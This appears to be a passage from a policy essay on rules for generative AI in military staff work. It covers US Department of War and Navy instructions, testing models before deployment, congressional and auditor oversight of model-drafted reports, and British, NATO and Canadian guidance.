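The department already has better rules for code than for staff work. Under the Department of War software instruction, developers must treat generated code as unverified input, and a person has to approve any change that affects security or safety. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, which an officer who has a model summarise the rules on detainees doesn't have to do. Vendors must guarantee by contract that they won't train outside models on the government's data, and must let officials audit how people use the tool.

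One paragraph of that instruction might apply more widely. It requires organisations to assess the risks of the particular use of "each AI-enabled capability", set measurable benchmarks, and confirm before deployment that the tool meets them. An agent that answers questions about travel policy is arguably such a capability, and the instruction applies to nearly all of the department's software. But the paragraph is under the heading "AI in software development", so an office that didn't want to test its agent could argue that the rule was written for programmers. The chief information officer could settle this with one sentence stating whether the paragraph covers such agents.

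An office could test a new model for staff work simply, by running a set of questions from its own files before the model goes live and again after every update. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* advocates a more ambitious stress test, using war games and experiments in military education. Unlike a set of questions, these would also show how people use the tool when they are tired and short of time.

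### Congress and the auditors

Congress can summon officials, withhold money, write rules into law and ask the Government Accountability Office to investigate. The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department but reports to both the secretary and Congress. Much of the visible congressional interest in military AI has concerned weapons, as with the Senate bill on human judgement and Gallego's letter.

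The department has mainly given Congress good news about AI in staff work. In May 2026 testimony, it cited an exercise order that the XVIII Airborne Corps produced on GenAI.mil in six weeks with nine writers, according to Military Times. Such an order traditionally took a much larger staff six to nine months. The new order took 54 person-weeks, but nobody can calculate the labor saved without knowing the size of the larger staff. A committee could ask for that figure and for the number of corrections subordinate units sent back.

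The Navy has chosen to measure the time that AI saves. Its chief information officer's memorandum on AI adoption, which AFCEA described after its release in early spring, has "Measuring Time Savings" in its title. Auditors depend on what offices choose to record, so if offices log the hours saved but not the errors found, auditors will have detailed evidence of the benefits and almost none of the drawbacks.

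Officials have boasted of having models draft reports to Congress, which legislators use to check on the department. Suppose a committee orders a report on how often GenAI.mil gives wrong answers, and a short-handed team has GenAI.mil write it. The report could mislead legislators even if nobody is dishonest, because the model will summarise whatever the team uploads. If no office has counted the errors, the model can produce several polished pages about training and safeguards instead of an error rate.

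Someone who receives a document from the department may also use a model to summarise it, and the loss of caveats compounds with each summary. In a hypothetical case, if the department's model keeps 80 per cent of the caveats in the source material and a committee aide's model keeps 80 per cent of those, only 64 per cent reach the legislator.

The Government Accountability Office and the inspector general can check a report by interviewing staff and examining files. They can't do this for all 1,400 or so reports a year, but they could pick 20 and trace every figure to its source. Tracing a figure takes far longer when nobody kept the prompts or a list of the uploaded documents. Congress could make this easier by requiring each report to state whether a model drafted it and to name the official who checked the figures. It would then know which reports to examine first, though offices might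 become less willing to admit using a model.

### Britain, NATO and Canada

Britain's main text is Joint Service Publication 936, which puts the Ministry of Defence's five ethical principles for AI into practice. Sari and Evans count almost 50 paragraphs on ethical questions and three on the law, and the passages on assurance, the process of showing that a system is fit for use, don't mention law. They call this imbalance striking. They want the ministry to work out what the law requires of AI systems and tell companies early, because otherwise it may have to choose between an expensive redesign and a system that might break the law.

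Their argument is mostly about systems used in operations, but it also affects some desk work. They think a tool for maintenance schedules is unlikely to raise any law of war question, but that a tool that collects prisoners' personal data or writes intelligence reports almost certainly will. Staff in the same headquarters could therefore have very different legal duties when using the same model, depending on the task.

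The British publication requires the organisation to identify the groups that will interact with an AI system and work out how well each needs to understand it. The Marine Corps message requires less of the organisation here, pointing users to training they can do themselves. The difference may be small in practice, since the British ministry also leaves individual staff to verify a model's output.

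NATO's AI strategy, first adopted in 2021, commits its members to developing and using AI in line with the law of war. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed, by 159 votes to two with five abstentions, that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system. Both are general principles, and a staff officer in a NATO headquarters couldn't use them to decide whether to keep a prompt.

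The Government of Canada published practical advice early, in its *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Its chief information officer described the guide as preliminary and addressed it to federal institutions in general, so it isn't a military rule. There is little public evidence of what these forces tell their own drafters, and any of them may have stricter internal orders.

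### How strict should the rules be?

The best argument for light rules is that people will go around heavy ones. Staff were using chatbots at home before the Pentagon gave them one, and an officer who has to fill out a form for every prompt may use a chatbot on a personal phone instead. The department would then lose the logs, the protection for its data and any chance of correcting a common error. Record-keeping also takes time. If each of the roughly 500,000 near-daily users spent an extra five minutes a day on it, the total would equal the full working day of about 5,200 people.

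Rules can also become burdensome even when a command intends to keep them light. Air Combat Command promises in its instruction to limit the barriers of "overly bureaucratic governance models", but the document runs to 31 pages, with stewards, working groups, maturity assessments and a board. A squadron commander who wants help with award citations could reasonably conclude that complying isn't worth the time.

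The case for stricter rules is strongest where users can't solve the problem by being careful. A user can't tell from the screen that the vendor has changed the model or that the document store contains a cancelled manual. The office that runs the portal can find out both, and a correction it makes protects every user. Requiring that office to test the model, announce version changes and label old editions takes none of the ordinary user's time, so it gives nobody a reason to switch to a chatbot on a personal phone.

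Duties on users are easier to defend if they depend on what the document does. An email about parking needs no record, but a regulation, an order, a legal opinion or a report to Congress might carry a short note listing the model, the sources and the person who checked them. At half an hour each, notes for all 1,400 reports to Congress would take 700 hours a year, less than half of one employee's time. Orders would be harder to cover, because there are far more of them and some can't wait half an hour. A headquarters could let staff complete the note afterwards for urgent orders, but staff under pressure would soon label most orders urgent.
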